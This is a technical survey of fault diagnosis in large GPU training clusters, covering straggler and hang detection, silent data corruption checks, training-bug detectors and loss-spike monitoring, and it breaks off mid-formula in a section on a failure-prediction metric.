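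*FLARE* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another Ant Group system, which begins by comparing the functions that each process is running. If one process is stuck loading data while the others are waiting in an exchange, that process is the source of the problem. If all of them are stuck in the same exchange, the software attaches a debugger to the GPUs and reads how many steps of the exchange each has completed. The connection with the lowest count indicates where the fault is.

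This took between 29 and 309 seconds in tests on 16 GPUs. The software reads all the GPUs in parallel, so the time should not grow much in larger jobs. The older method is to stop the job and test the connections between groups of GPUs, which can take more than half an hour with 1,000 GPUs.

### SCOUT: giving the peers identical work

A rank may be slow only because it received a harder piece of work. SCOUT, released in August 2026, rules this out by having the ranks repeat the same calculation.

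One method groups ranks that hold the same part of the model in different copies. In the Llama 3 configuration with 128 copies, this gives groups of 128. Between training steps, the ranks in a group rerun a small part of the model, such as one layer, with identical inputs and random numbers. If one rank is still slower than the rest, differences in the data can't be the reason. These reruns can also expose silent data corruption.

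SCOUT times computing and communication separately. When communication is slow, every rank in the exchange has the same delay, so SCOUT looks for overlaps between slow groups. Suppose ranks 4 and 5 form one slow group and ranks 4 and 12 form another. Rank 4 is in both, so SCOUT recommends replacing the machine that hosts it.

The reruns take little time because they cover only a small part of the model. Wang estimates the extra cost as V/(IN), where V is the number of input versions, I the number of training steps between reruns and N the number of layers. With three versions, a rerun every 20 steps and 50 layers, this comes to

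3 / (20 × 50) = 0.3%.

SCOUT diagnoses hangs using a separate process that keeps running on the CPU after training gets stuck. Each rank records which exchange it is about to enter, and the process compares these records. It identifies a rank as faulty only if the records of more than half the group match. In a group of two, a mismatch doesn't show which rank is at fault, so both remain suspects.

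### How well the systems work in practice

The companies report speed in more detail than accuracy.

| System | Where it has run | Reported speed | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder | ByteDance, over a year, jobs with up to 10,000 GPUs or more | 3.6 s of analysis, after 4 min of abnormal readings | 90.4% precision and 88.3% recall on 150 faults |
| Mycroft | ByteDance, since October 2024, jobs with up to tens of thousands of GPUs | 90% of problems detected within 15 s; 60% of causes found within another 20 s | False-alarm rate unknown |
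| CCL-D | Ant Group, one year, 4,000 GPUs | 6 min for hangs, 2 min for slowdowns | Identified all six fault types in tests on 16 GPUs |
| FLARE | Ant Group, over eight months, 6,000 GPUs | Up to 309 s to locate a stuck GPU in tests | 9 of 11 reported software slowdowns were real |
| SCOUT | Tests on 16 GPUs | No production figures | Located the slow rank in 3 of 3 tests |

Deng and colleagues also report a 100% detection rate for Mycroft, but they checked it against jobs already known to be abnormal, so the figure doesn't account for problems that nobody noticed. In November and December 2024, Mycroft detected 13,221 interruptions and searched for the cause of 1,253 of them. In 705 of those cases, it narrowed the cause down to a single network connection. The false-alarm rate is unknown because the team could not establish the true cause of every case.

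CCL-D spends the first five of its six minutes waiting, because saving a checkpoint can also cause a long pause. It then treats the exchange as stuck and takes up to a minute to find the rank. In the month before Ant Group introduced CCL-D, engineers took an average of 47 hours to diagnose each of four hangs and 74 hours to diagnose each of four slowdowns. In a month of use, CCL-D diagnosed 18 hangs and 10 slowdowns within minutes.

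The improvement is probably real, but these figures may exaggerate it. They include only eight manual cases, and the same paper gives a much lower estimate of diagnosis time for a cluster of 1,000 GPUs. Hangs and slowdowns there took 70 hours to diagnose over three months, or about 2.2 hours for each of roughly 32 incidents. Evidence from the largest jobs is also limited, since only three of the 36 cases in the before-and-after comparison involved more than 2,048 GPUs.

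All of SCOUT's results come from faults that Wang introduced on purpose. In the slow-computing tests, one rank had a 250-millisecond delay, while a rerun without a fault took less than 1.6 milliseconds. A real straggler could be much harder to distinguish.

### Removing a whole group of suspects

Finding the exact machine can take too long to be worthwhile, so ByteRobust, the ByteDance system that Wan and colleagues describe, may remove a whole group of suspect machines to resume training sooner.

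When a job hangs, ByteRobust collects the list of active functions from every training process and groups the processes with identical lists. It treats the largest groups as healthy, then looks for a communication group that the remaining processes share and removes every machine in it. For a slowdown, it repeats the comparison every ten seconds for five rounds and removes the communication group flagged most often. Standby machines that have already passed health checks replace the removed ones.

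When one job hung, the software removed six machines and restarted the job. Several days of stress tests then showed that two of the six had defective GPU cores and the other four were healthy.

The choice depends on how many GPUs would sit idle during a longer diagnosis. Suppose a job uses N GPUs and an exact diagnosis would take t hours longer than a rough one. Removing the group also takes h healthy GPUs out of service for r hours. Leaving aside the cost of keeping standby machines, removal saves GPU time if

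N × t > h × r.

ByteDance gives an example with 9,600 GPUs in which a suspect group has eight machines, only one or two of them faulty. Each machine has eight GPUs, so if one machine is faulty, removing the whole group takes 56 healthy GPUs out of use. If an exact diagnosis took another half hour, waiting for it would waste 4,800 GPU-hours across the 9,600 GPUs. The 56 healthy GPUs would have to be out of service for about 86 hours to waste as much.

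Faster diagnosis makes it harder to justify removing healthy machines along with the faulty one. If software could find the exact machine in one extra minute, the wait would waste only 160 GPU-hours. Removing the whole group would then save GPU time only if the healthy machines were back in service within about three hours.

A second limit is the supply of spares. ByteRobust sets the number of standby machines from past failure rates, and in one test it kept four for a job with 1,024 machines. Removing a group of eight would use them all, and the job would have to wait for four more to be prepared.

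Wan and colleagues accept this drawback because they prioritize resuming training over finding the exact fault. In two jobs on 9,600 GPUs, removing suspect groups resolved 24 hangs and slowdowns without human help. With all of ByteRobust's recovery methods, productive training took up to 97% of the running time.

### Where comparing machines fails

Peer comparison works only if most of the peers are healthy. At ByteDance, restarting one network switch could take 32 of 600 machines offline at once. The effects spread to the other machines within milliseconds, so Minder could hardly identify where they had started. Such cases made up less than 1% of faults, and a separate monitor covered the switches.

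If the whole cluster slows down equally, no machine stands out, so engineers have to compare the job's speed with its own past speed. Cui and colleagues' system does this by looking for sudden drops in training speed, but a drop shared by every machine does not show which part of the cluster caused it.

Conversely, uneven work can make a healthy machine look faulty. Some ranks may receive larger images or have extra coordinating duties. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few specialised parts of the network, some parts may receive more tokens than others. Several of the slow ranks that CCL-D found at Ant Group had unequal amounts of data or computation. CCL-D had correctly identified the ranks holding up the job, but replacing their machines would not have helped.

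SCOUT's identical reruns address this problem only for the calculations they repeat. They miss faults that do not recur during a rerun.

Software bugs are even harder to find this way because every machine usually runs the same code. Cui and colleagues counted 135 slowdowns over three months in a cluster with more than 6,000 GPUs, and 78 of them came from changes to software or settings. Such slowdowns can be present from the first step, in which case comparing a job with its own past does not reveal them either. Holmes, an earlier system that compares irregularities across workers, can diagnose errors and sudden slowdowns but not these persistent ones.

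FLARE compares a new job with past healthy jobs that used similar software and a similar number of GPUs. One measurement is the delay between the CPU requesting an operation and the GPU starting it. Short delays are a bad sign, because in a healthy job the CPU sends requests well ahead of time and they wait in a queue. If the CPU keeps stopping for unnecessary work, the queue empties and the GPU starts each new request almost immediately.

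FLARE compares the full distribution of a job's delays with those from healthy jobs, using the Wasserstein distance. This measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move, on average, to match another. FLARE issues a warning if the distance is greater than any found between healthy jobs.

In one job with 256 GPUs, this comparison revealed that a developer had left a timing tool on. Turning it off raised the share of the GPUs' theoretical computing power in use from 41.4% to 42.5%, a gain too small to stand out in overall training speed. Another job lost far more computing power after engineers moved an 80-billion-parameter model to different training software. FLARE's measurements of calculation speed showed that one matrix now had a width of 8,484, which the GPUs handled inefficiently. Padding it to 8,512 raised the share of computing power in use from 27% to 36%.

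In a one-week trial with 113 jobs, FLARE reported 11 software slowdowns, of which 9 were real. One false alarm came from a job with images of different sizes and the other from a model that kept part of its data on CPUs. The method also can't evaluate a job with a substantially new model design until engineers have collected examples of healthy runs.

If a job fails again after a restart or after the removal of suspect machines, ByteRobust reverts to an earlier version of the code in case a recent change introduced a bug. Faulty GPU memory can cause crashes from illegal memory access, but user code caused 41 of 62 such crashes in one month of ByteDance jobs with more than 2,000 GPUs. Across 19 large jobs, reverting the code resolved 9.2% of failures.

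## How are wrong calculations found when nothing crashes?

A GPU can return a wrong number without reporting an error because its built-in protection covers stored data better than arithmetic. Its memory keeps extra bits, called an error-correcting code, that let the hardware repair one flipped bit and detect two. If a multiplication unit produces a wrong answer, the memory stores that answer as it would any other, so the code can't detect the error.

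The damage from a flipped bit depends on which bit it is. Much of training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Flipping the last digit bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, while flipping the top exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately flipped bits during training and found that only flips in the exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss.

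Two studies from the OSDI systems conference in July 2026 describe real faults at ByteDance. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 GPUs that silently miscalculated. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in testing before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year into service. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. The faulty GPUs' temperatures, clock speeds and error counts looked the same as those of healthy GPUs.

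In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a value near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When the same GPU ran a small training program 50 times with identical settings, only one run went wrong. The fault also appeared only for certain ranges of input values, so a GPU like this can pass a general test and still fail in training.

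### From one bad value to the whole model

The exchange of gradients carries a bad value to every rank. If one of 128 copies of the model contributes 10²⁰ where the others contribute ordinary numbers, the average is still nearly 10¹⁸. The optimizer then stores traces of it. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square. With the settings that Altenbernd and colleagues used, they are

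m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

and the parameter moves by about ηm/√v. A bad gradient loses half its weight in m after about 7 steps, but in v that takes about 693 steps. While v is too large, the parameter moves too little. In one test v reached infinity, and training stalled completely.

Most runs limit this damage with gradient clipping, which scales the whole gradient down if its norm exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and one corrupted entry is 10 million. Clipping divides every entry by 10 million, so the corrupted entry becomes 1 and the healthy ones shrink to almost zero. If the norm overflows to infinity, clipping multiplies the gradient by zero. The optimizer then updates the parameters using only its average of past gradients, and every GPU's work in that step is lost.

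Silent corruption can also cause a crash somewhere else, which leads engineers to look for a bug in the code. Zheng and colleagues describe a GPU that miscounted the tokens going to different parts of a model. The program later stopped with a size-mismatch error at a line of code that was correct. In another case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint, and six had loss spikes at different steps while the rest ran normally. A bug in the code would usually have caused a problem at the same step in every run.

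### Three older methods

In one ByteDance job with about 10,000 GPUs, a single silent fault in one GPU made the loss and gradient norm jump. Engineers removed the GPU and resumed training. Lei and colleagues argue that none of the three established ways of finding a GPU with silent faults works well enough at this scale.

Offline diagnostics stop the job and run the manufacturer's test calculations. They can take more than eight hours to identify one faulty GPU, and they miss faults that only the training data triggers. Estimates of how many faulty GPUs they catch vary widely. Lei and colleagues cite 70% from earlier work at ByteDance, but in their own test the diagnostics caught only two of eight, and Zheng and colleagues found 30%. The lower figures come partly from the choice of GPUs. The eight had all passed strict tests before they joined the cluster, and those tests had already screened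 out GPUs with easily detected faults.

Another method reruns part of the training job on groups of machines. ByteRobust, for example, groups the machines in two ways. If 100 machines form a grid of ten rows and ten columns, engineers can run the same work on each row and then on each column. Wrong results from row 3 and column 7 point to the machine where they cross. The test uses the real workload, but the machines cannot do new training while it runs.

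Checksums test a matrix multiplication while the job runs. To check the product of matrices A and B, software adds up each row of the result and compares the totals with a shorter calculation:

(AB)1 = A(B1),

where 1 is a column of ones. Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those totals also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty GPU had returned 54 instead of 50, the second total would be 97. For matrices of size n × n, the check needs about n² multiplications, against n³ for the full product. The trouble is that bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding alone makes the totals differ and sets off false alarms.

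### Checking the arithmetic during training

AEGIS, a system built by Lei and colleagues, makes checksums usable by computing their totals before the GPU rounds its results. GPUs add up the products in a 32-bit format and round to the less precise bfloat16 only at the end. In tests with injected errors, checksums computed after rounding achieved comparable detection only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

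A mismatch only makes a calculation suspect. AEGIS saves the few rows and columns it needs to repeat the calculation, then repeats it while the GPU waits for data from other machines. It reports a fault only if the two results differ in at least one bit. AEGIS raises the threshold for suspicion after an alert and lowers it again when no more alerts follow, which keeps the number of repeats manageable.

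AEGIS also uses calculations that training already does twice. To save memory, training software often discards activations after the model's prediction and recomputes them to calculate the gradient. The two versions should be identical, so AEGIS compares a short fingerprint of each.

In 35 million GPU-hours, the system found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three incidents caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss. The system found 12 by comparing repeated calculations and the other six through checksums and related warnings. All the faults recurred on the same GPUs, and incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second as engineers removed the faulty GPUs.

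ByteDance's rate works out to one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Meta's six incidents during Llama 3 training work out to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. The difference may be partly due to hardware, but ByteDance also searched more thoroughly for incidents.

The true rate could be higher still, because AEGIS applied checksums to only a sample of operations to limit overhead. In smaller tests, checking all the matrix multiplications added about 2.4% overhead. Other methods found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover. AEGIS caught all eight GPUs in the comparison with diagnostics, but that test favoured it because the GPUs were already known to fail during training.

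### Watching the size of parameter updates

Altenbernd and colleagues, whose paper appeared in April 2026, look for harm to the model instead of checking each multiplication. Their detector measures how far the optimizer is about to move the parameters. For parameter p at step t, the move is

U = ηm / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The detector calculates the root mean square of these moves in each group of parameters and takes the largest as R_t. It raises an alarm if R_t changes too abruptly from one step to the next:

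|R_t − R_{t−1}| > μ / (α√ΔG_t).

Here μ is the average change in R during the early part of training, α sets the sensitivity, and ΔG_t is the rise in the gradient norm before clipping. With α at 0.05, the value used in the main tests, a rise of 4 in the gradient norm sets the threshold at 10μ, and a rise of 100 lowers it to 2μ. If the norm does not rise, there is no alarm, however much R changes. An infinite or invalid norm always triggers an alarm.

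To test the detector, the researchers flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications and restored them afterwards, so that only the calculation was wrong. Faults during the model's predictions mostly did little harm, but those during the gradient calculation were much worse. In some runs, the gradient norm rose from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹.

The main experiment trained three models for 10,000 steps each. A fault occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. After an alarm, the software recomputed the latest step and used the new result. The table gives the final loss on held-out text.

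| Parameters | No faults | Faults | Faults, with suspect steps recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without recomputation, the faults set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps. The detector added about 1% to the running time and raised no false alarms in the fault-free runs.

The recovery looks complete partly because the researchers switched off the faults during each recomputation. A real GPU might make the same mistake again. In Zheng and colleagues' replays, some defective GPUs failed every time and others once in 100 million attempts. If a GPU always fails in the same way, repeating the step on it would give the same wrong answer and make that answer look correct, so repeating the step on different hardware is safer. The recovery experiments also used only one GPU at a time, with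 far more faults than a real run would have.

### Why the repeat has to be exact

Recomputation can expose a hardware fault only if healthy hardware always gives the same output from the same inputs and state. Large training jobs do not behave this way by default. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but (1 − 10²⁰) + 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding. GPUs may add numbers in whatever order they become ready, and communication software may change the order when a network card fails. Moving a job from 128 GPUs to 64 changed the loss by more than a faulty GPU did.

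ByteDance therefore fixes the order of additions and exchanges in its production runs. Choices such as the order of the data are still random, but the software can reproduce them from a saved starting number. Zheng and colleagues measured a difference of less than 0.01% in step time and a 70% reduction in debugging time. The main drawback seems to be the engineering work, since the team had to turn off automatic tuning and rewrite some GPU operations. A company without fast replacements for those operations could lose more speed.

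With repeatable calculation in place, ByteDance's SDCHunter can search for a faulty GPU after something suspicious happens:

1. It divides the job into two halves and gives both the same data.
2. It compares fingerprints of the results that pass between stages of the model, usually for fewer than 100 steps. If the halves disagree and it is unclear which is wrong, a third set of machines repeats the work.
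3. It removes the suspect group, and training resumes within an hour.
4. It compares the group's intermediate results with those of healthy machines until it finds the first difference and the GPU that produced it. This takes up to another hour but does not hold up training.

SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs by the time of the paper. Taking a fingerprint after every GPU operation would have located faults more directly, but it made training steps almost eight times as long. Heavy recording also made two faulty GPUs fail less often, probably because it changed the timing of their work.

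SDCHunter starts only after a visible symptom, and 15 of the 18 incidents that AEGIS found had none. AEGIS can catch such incidents because it checks continuously, but the checks slow every step slightly.

### Rules for a correct training program

Recomputation misses most software errors because a program with the wrong instructions usually gives the same wrong answer twice. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 88 silent training errors with known causes. User code and training frameworks each accounted for 32% of them, and hardware for only 12%. Most cases came from public bug reports, so hardware faults in private clusters are probably underrepresented.

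One of the errors affected BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. The software split most layers across several GPUs but gave each GPU a full copy of some small layers. A bug made it clip the gradients for these small layers on only the first GPU, so the copies slowly drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers noticed the problem after ten days, while investigating something else.

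Jiang and colleagues' tool, TrainCheck, looks for broken rules instead of unusual numbers. It learns the rules from small example programs known to work. As the programs run, it records function calls and changes to the model, storing fingerprints of large blocks of numbers instead of the numbers themselves. It then tries general patterns, such as "these two values stay equal" or "this call always changes the parameters". For each candidate rule, it compares the cases where the rule held with those where it failed and looks for a condition that separates them. If it finds none, it discards the rule.

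For BLOOM, the candidate rule was that parameters on different GPUs should be equal. In the example program, the rule held in only one case for every 38 where it failed, because most layers were split across GPUs. TrainCheck found that it always held for parameters marked as not split. A method that kept only rules with few exceptions would have discarded it.

TrainCheck learned the rule from a run on two GPUs. When the researchers reproduced the BLOOM bug, it raised an alarm in the third step, one step after clipping began. It detected 18 of 20 real errors within one step of the cause. Detectors that monitored loss, accuracy and gradient norm found two of the 20. TrainCheck also helped uncover six new bugs in widely used training libraries.

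Checking 100 rules with TrainCheck usually slowed training by less than 2%, though very small programs took up to 1.6 times as long. The false-positive rate was below 2% when the rules came from five or six similar programs. The researchers also sorted their programs into four classes by type of task and applied the rules from each class to the others. The rate rose for only one class, from 0.65% to 2.62%. Engineers may still have to sort through irrelevant alerts. In one investigation, rules from a different kind of model produced 100 alerts, of which 52 pointed to the real problem. The tests used at most eight GPUs. TrainCheck can't monitor what happens inside compiled code. It also can't determine whether a number is too large, so it would not detect unstable learning.

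### Checks before the run starts

Engineers can catch some of these errors before starting the full run. *TTrace* (2025) compares the intermediate results of a distributed program with those of a trusted reference program, allowing for expected rounding differences. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) points out that such tests provide evidence, but not proof, that two programs agree.

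Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, do aim for proof. Their system starts from two descriptions of a training step, one written as if for a single enormous GPU and the other divided among many. It checks that

g(x) = f(x) for every input x,

where f is the single-GPU version and g the distributed one. It does this with algebra, without running the model. Suppose f calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the distributed version has one GPU calculate w₁x₁ and another w₂x₂. If the plan leaves out the exchange that adds the two, each GPU has only half the answer. The formulas differ whatever the numbers are, so the system finds the error without having to distinguish it from rounding.

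A frontier model has too many operations for one such comparison. TrainVerify splits the step into stages, proves each separately and links the proofs. It also replaces large matrices with small ones of the same structure, using a proof that the result carries over to full size. Verifying the plans for Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) took up to half a day.

The proof covers only the plan. It assumes that the single-GPU description is right and that the compiler, communication software and hardware carry out the plan correctly. TrainCheck gives no such guarantee, but it monitors the actual run. This matters because many errors lie outside the model's own code. *torchtest2* (2026), a paper on a tool that tests models before training, found that such a tool could not catch 15 of 18 errors from the TrainCheck study. These included data lost in transfers between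 GPUs and mistakes in the training loop.

### Sorting a year of crashes

Hardware and software faults can also occur together and look like one problem. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes such a case at OpenAI, though not in a training run. Programs in Rockset, a data service that ChatGPT uses for search, were crashing because functions seemed to return to impossible memory addresses. Engineers studied a few crash dumps (saved copies of a program's memory and state), but each explanation they tried conflicted with some of the evidence. They also ruled out hardware because the crashes had occurred in several regions and on several types of machine.

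The team then had ChatGPT write a script to extract the processor's state from each dump and classify the crash. They ran it on every production Rockset dump from the previous year and found two separate patterns. In one, the processor's record of its place in memory was off by eight bytes. These crashes all came from one region and had a clear starting date, and engineers traced them to a single physical machine. Several weeks of stress tests failed to reproduce the fault, but the crashes stopped once the machine was out of service.

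The other crashes were spread across many clusters. Once engineers set aside the misleading crashes from the faulty machine, they could see that all the others happened while the program was handling an exception, a signal that something needs special treatment. The cause was an 18-year-old bug in libunwind, an open-source library. For the length of one instruction, about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, the library left an address where the operating system could overwrite it.

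Rockset interrupted its own programs about every 10⁻² seconds of processor time to measure their work, so the chance of hitting that gap was about 10⁻⁸ per exception. An overloaded machine could produce 10,000 exceptions a second and so crash about every 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours. OpenAI switched to another library and submitted a fix for libunwind. It also added the processor's state to its crash logs, so engineers can recognise another machine with the same hardware fault without analysing the full dumps.

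## What do loss and gradient curves show, and when do they warn too late?

Training can become unstable even when every machine is working properly and every calculation is correct. Engineers watch for this on a dashboard with a few curves, the most familiar being the loss and the gradient norm. The loss shows whether the model's predictions are improving, but it is averaged over a whole batch and can follow its expected trend while a particular ability changes. The gradient norm shows how strongly the latest batch pushes on the parameters. A third curve, the update size, shows how far the optimizer moves the parameters after clipping the gradient and averaging it with earlier ones.

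Other curves come from inside the model. In each layer, a mechanism called attention sets how much each token draws on other tokens. The model calculates a score sᵢ for each of those tokens and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to one:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Two tokens with scores of 1 and 2 get weights of 27% and 73%, but with scores of 10 and 20, the second gets more than 99.99%. If the largest score keeps growing, the model ends up using only that token.

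In a mixture-of-experts model, engineers also track how many tokens go to each expert, a specialised part of the network. If the model has 128 experts and sends each token to six of them, each expert receives 4.7% of tokens when the load is even.

### A moving-average alarm

A common alarm rule compares each new value x with the mean μ and standard deviation s of the values just before it. It raises an alert if

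x > μ + ks,

where k sets the sensitivity. Suppose the last five losses were 2.03, 1.97, 2.01, 1.99 and 2.00. Their mean is 2.00 and their standard deviation is 0.02. The loss then starts to diverge, and its distance from 2.00 doubles at every step.

| New loss | Mean of the previous five | Standard deviation | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 2.000 | 0.020 | 2.5 |
| 2.10 | 2.004 | 0.027 | 3.6 |
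| 2.20 | 2.030 | 0.040 | 4.2 |
| 2.40 | 2.068 | 0.077 | 4.3 |
| 2.80 | 2.150 | 0.141 | 4.6 |

The alarm goes off at the first high value with k = 2, one step later with k = 3, and two steps later with k = 4. It never goes off with k = 5 because the high losses enter the mean and the standard deviation, so the score levels off at 4.7 even if the loss keeps doubling its distance.

A low k gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. If healthy losses followed a normal distribution and the window were long enough to estimate it well, a run of 450,000 steps would have about 10,200 false alarms at k = 2, 600 at k = 3, 14 at k = 4 and probably none at k = 5. Real losses have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the true numbers would be higher.

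A longer window dilutes the high values, and a median-based score resists them better. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, uses the score

z = (x − m) / (1.4826 × MAD),

where m is the median over a window covering 1% of the run and MAD is the median absolute deviation. The factor 1.4826 puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary z-score. A spike begins when z rises above 5 and ends when it stays below 2 for three steps.

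The team used this score to count spikes across whole runs. Its live monitor has simpler rules, based on those in *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier model. Every 30 minutes, the monitor checks the latest losses and restarts the run from a checkpoint if it finds ten in a row above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. A looser test only notifies the engineers. The monitor ignores brief spikes because it requires ten high losses in a row, but a serious spike can continue for up to half an hour before the next check.

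The right values for fixed limits also depend on the data. The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, had an average loss of 0.88 at the end of its first training phase. After the data changed, the average rose to 1.10, and it was still 0.98 at the end of the second phase. With the old limits, ordinary steps would have met the first condition.

### Spikes, divergence and how much warning they give

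A loss spike is a sharp rise in the loss that soon passes. In a divergence, the loss rises and does not recover. The first phase of the 375-billion-parameter run lasted 210,000 steps, and its final history contains 83 spikes. Half of them lasted four steps or fewer. In one, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training continued unaffected. Another 184 spikes occurred in stretches of training that the team later discarded. In one of those, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps.

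Many spikes do no lasting harm. *BioMatrix* (2026), a paper on a model trained on text and biological data, compares checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and finds essentially the same loss on held-out data. An alarm for every spike would therefore often interrupt healthy training.

The gradient norm gives little advance warning. The K2-Horizon team tested whether it rose before spikes, controlling for the number of recent spikes and the time since the last one. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm over the previous ten steps almost doubled the odds of a spike. Readings from 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably improve the prediction. The rise in the last ten steps may itself be part of the spike. Fewer than one step in 700 began a spike, so a spike is still unlikely at any given step even when the odds double.

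Some divergences take much longer to develop. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a "time-bomb spike" in one of two 404-million-parameter models trained at different learning rates. Their losses were almost identical for most of training, but then the loss of the model with the higher rate began to rise and never recovered.

They traced it to the model's last layer, which gives every possible next token a score and uses softmax to convert the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a steady rise in all the scores should be harmless. But the gaps between bfloat16 numbers widen as the numbers get larger. Scores of 1.1 and 1.2 remain distinct in bfloat16, but if both rise by 100, they both round to 101.

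Chen and colleagues measured this rounding error by repeating the calculation with 32-bit numbers. The error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure, so it could serve as an early warning. Lower precision made the failure happen sooner, and a 32-bit last layer prevented it. The experiments used small models and unusually high learning rates. They also omitted weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at each step and delays this failure. They don't show how often time-bomb spikes would occur in a normal frontier run.

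### Bad data, unstable optimisation or faulty hardware?

A loss curve alone rarely shows the cause of a spike. An unusual batch, such as one with very repetitive text, can produce a large gradient. AdamW can then worsen the spike, because its average of squared gradients reacts much more slowly than its average gradient. For example, if all gradients suddenly become ten times as large and stay that way, then with common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999 and no clipping, the updates are almost five times their former size ten steps later.

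Engineers can separate the causes by returning to a checkpoint and repeating the steps:

- If the spike disappears when the software skips one batch, that batch helped to trigger it.
- If the same batch causes no spike from a different checkpoint, the data alone is not to blame. The parameters or the optimizer's averages had made the model vulnerable.
- If exact repeats disagree, or the spike occurs only on certain machines, hardware is the likely cause.

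Altenbernd and colleagues found that small loss spikes from hardware faults look like those in normal training. Attention scores can help distinguish the two. They usually change smoothly, so a sudden huge jump strongly suggests a calculation error.

Repeating the steps around a spike can take many attempts, as the largest K2-Horizon run shows. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The team resumed from step 199,500, and six of ten attempts reached step 199,538. Five of those six spiked within a few steps of it, which makes a random hardware fault unlikely. When the team went back to step 196,000, training passed the same point without a spike. If the repeat used the same data, as it normally would, both the model's state and the batch must have contributed to the spike.

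More spikes followed. The run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times and got past the spikes only when it restarted from step 200,000. The team deliberately set no limit on repeated restarts in the monitor, so that a cluster of failures would lead an engineer to choose an earlier checkpoint.

### From skipping data to changing the training

In 2022, the usual remedy for a loss spike was to return to an earlier checkpoint and avoid whatever had triggered the spike. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training, describes two well-known cases. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM had roughly 20 spikes, and its engineers returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each one and skipped the data that had triggered it. For OPT-175B, Meta's engineers lowered the learning rate before restarting.

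Developers still skip data to deal with small, isolated problems. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a run that skipped five updates whenever the gradient norm exceeded 5, which happened only twice. But Chen and colleagues found that skipping the triggering batches only postponed later spikes. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss hid the spikes but made the model learn less well.

Recent work therefore tries to remove the cause of the instability. DeepSeek had recurring spikes while training models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), returning to a checkpoint helped only temporarily. The spikes always came with extreme values in the expert layers, and routing tokens to experts seemed to make these values worse.

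DeepSeek limited certain values in those layers to between −10 and 10 and developed anticipatory routing, in which the model computes with its current parameters but chooses experts with parameters from some steps earlier. This delay breaks the feedback between the router and the rest of the model. Anticipatory routing adds about 20% to the running time, so the software switches it on only after a spike and a short return to a checkpoint, then switches it off again. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why the two changes work.

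Chen and colleagues instead change the optimizer in the last layer, where AdamW makes the scores drift because it rescales each parameter's update separately. Switching that layer to a simpler optimizer, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, kept the scores and the rounding error nearly flat. *CAST* (2026) clips gradients at a level that adapts to the run's history. With this method, the gradient norm exceeded twice its recent median only once between steps 501 and 5,000, compared with 21 or 22 times for two versions of a related method.

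Restarting from a checkpoint remains the fallback. The K2-Horizon team rolled the largest model's main training back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, not counting routine restarts. The longest rollback undid 4,217 steps, about 2% of the first phase.

### Can the usual signals predict a failure?

Fatima (2025), in *A Proactive Reliability Metric for Detecting Failures in Large Language Model Training*, reports much longer warnings from familiar signals. Her R-Metric combines the rate of hardware errors (H), the variance of gradient norms among workers (G), and the gap between the latest loss on held-out text and its recent average (V):

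R = 0.10H + 0.45G + 0.70V.

The software ranks each signal against its last 100 values, smooths the rank and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm if R exceeds 0.57. Fatima reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.973 in 720 simulated runs and 1.00 in tests on real hardware. Its alarms gave an average of 255 steps' warning.

The published formula does not fit these results. It converts a smoothed rank r with

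1 / (1 + exp(−4(r − 0.5))),

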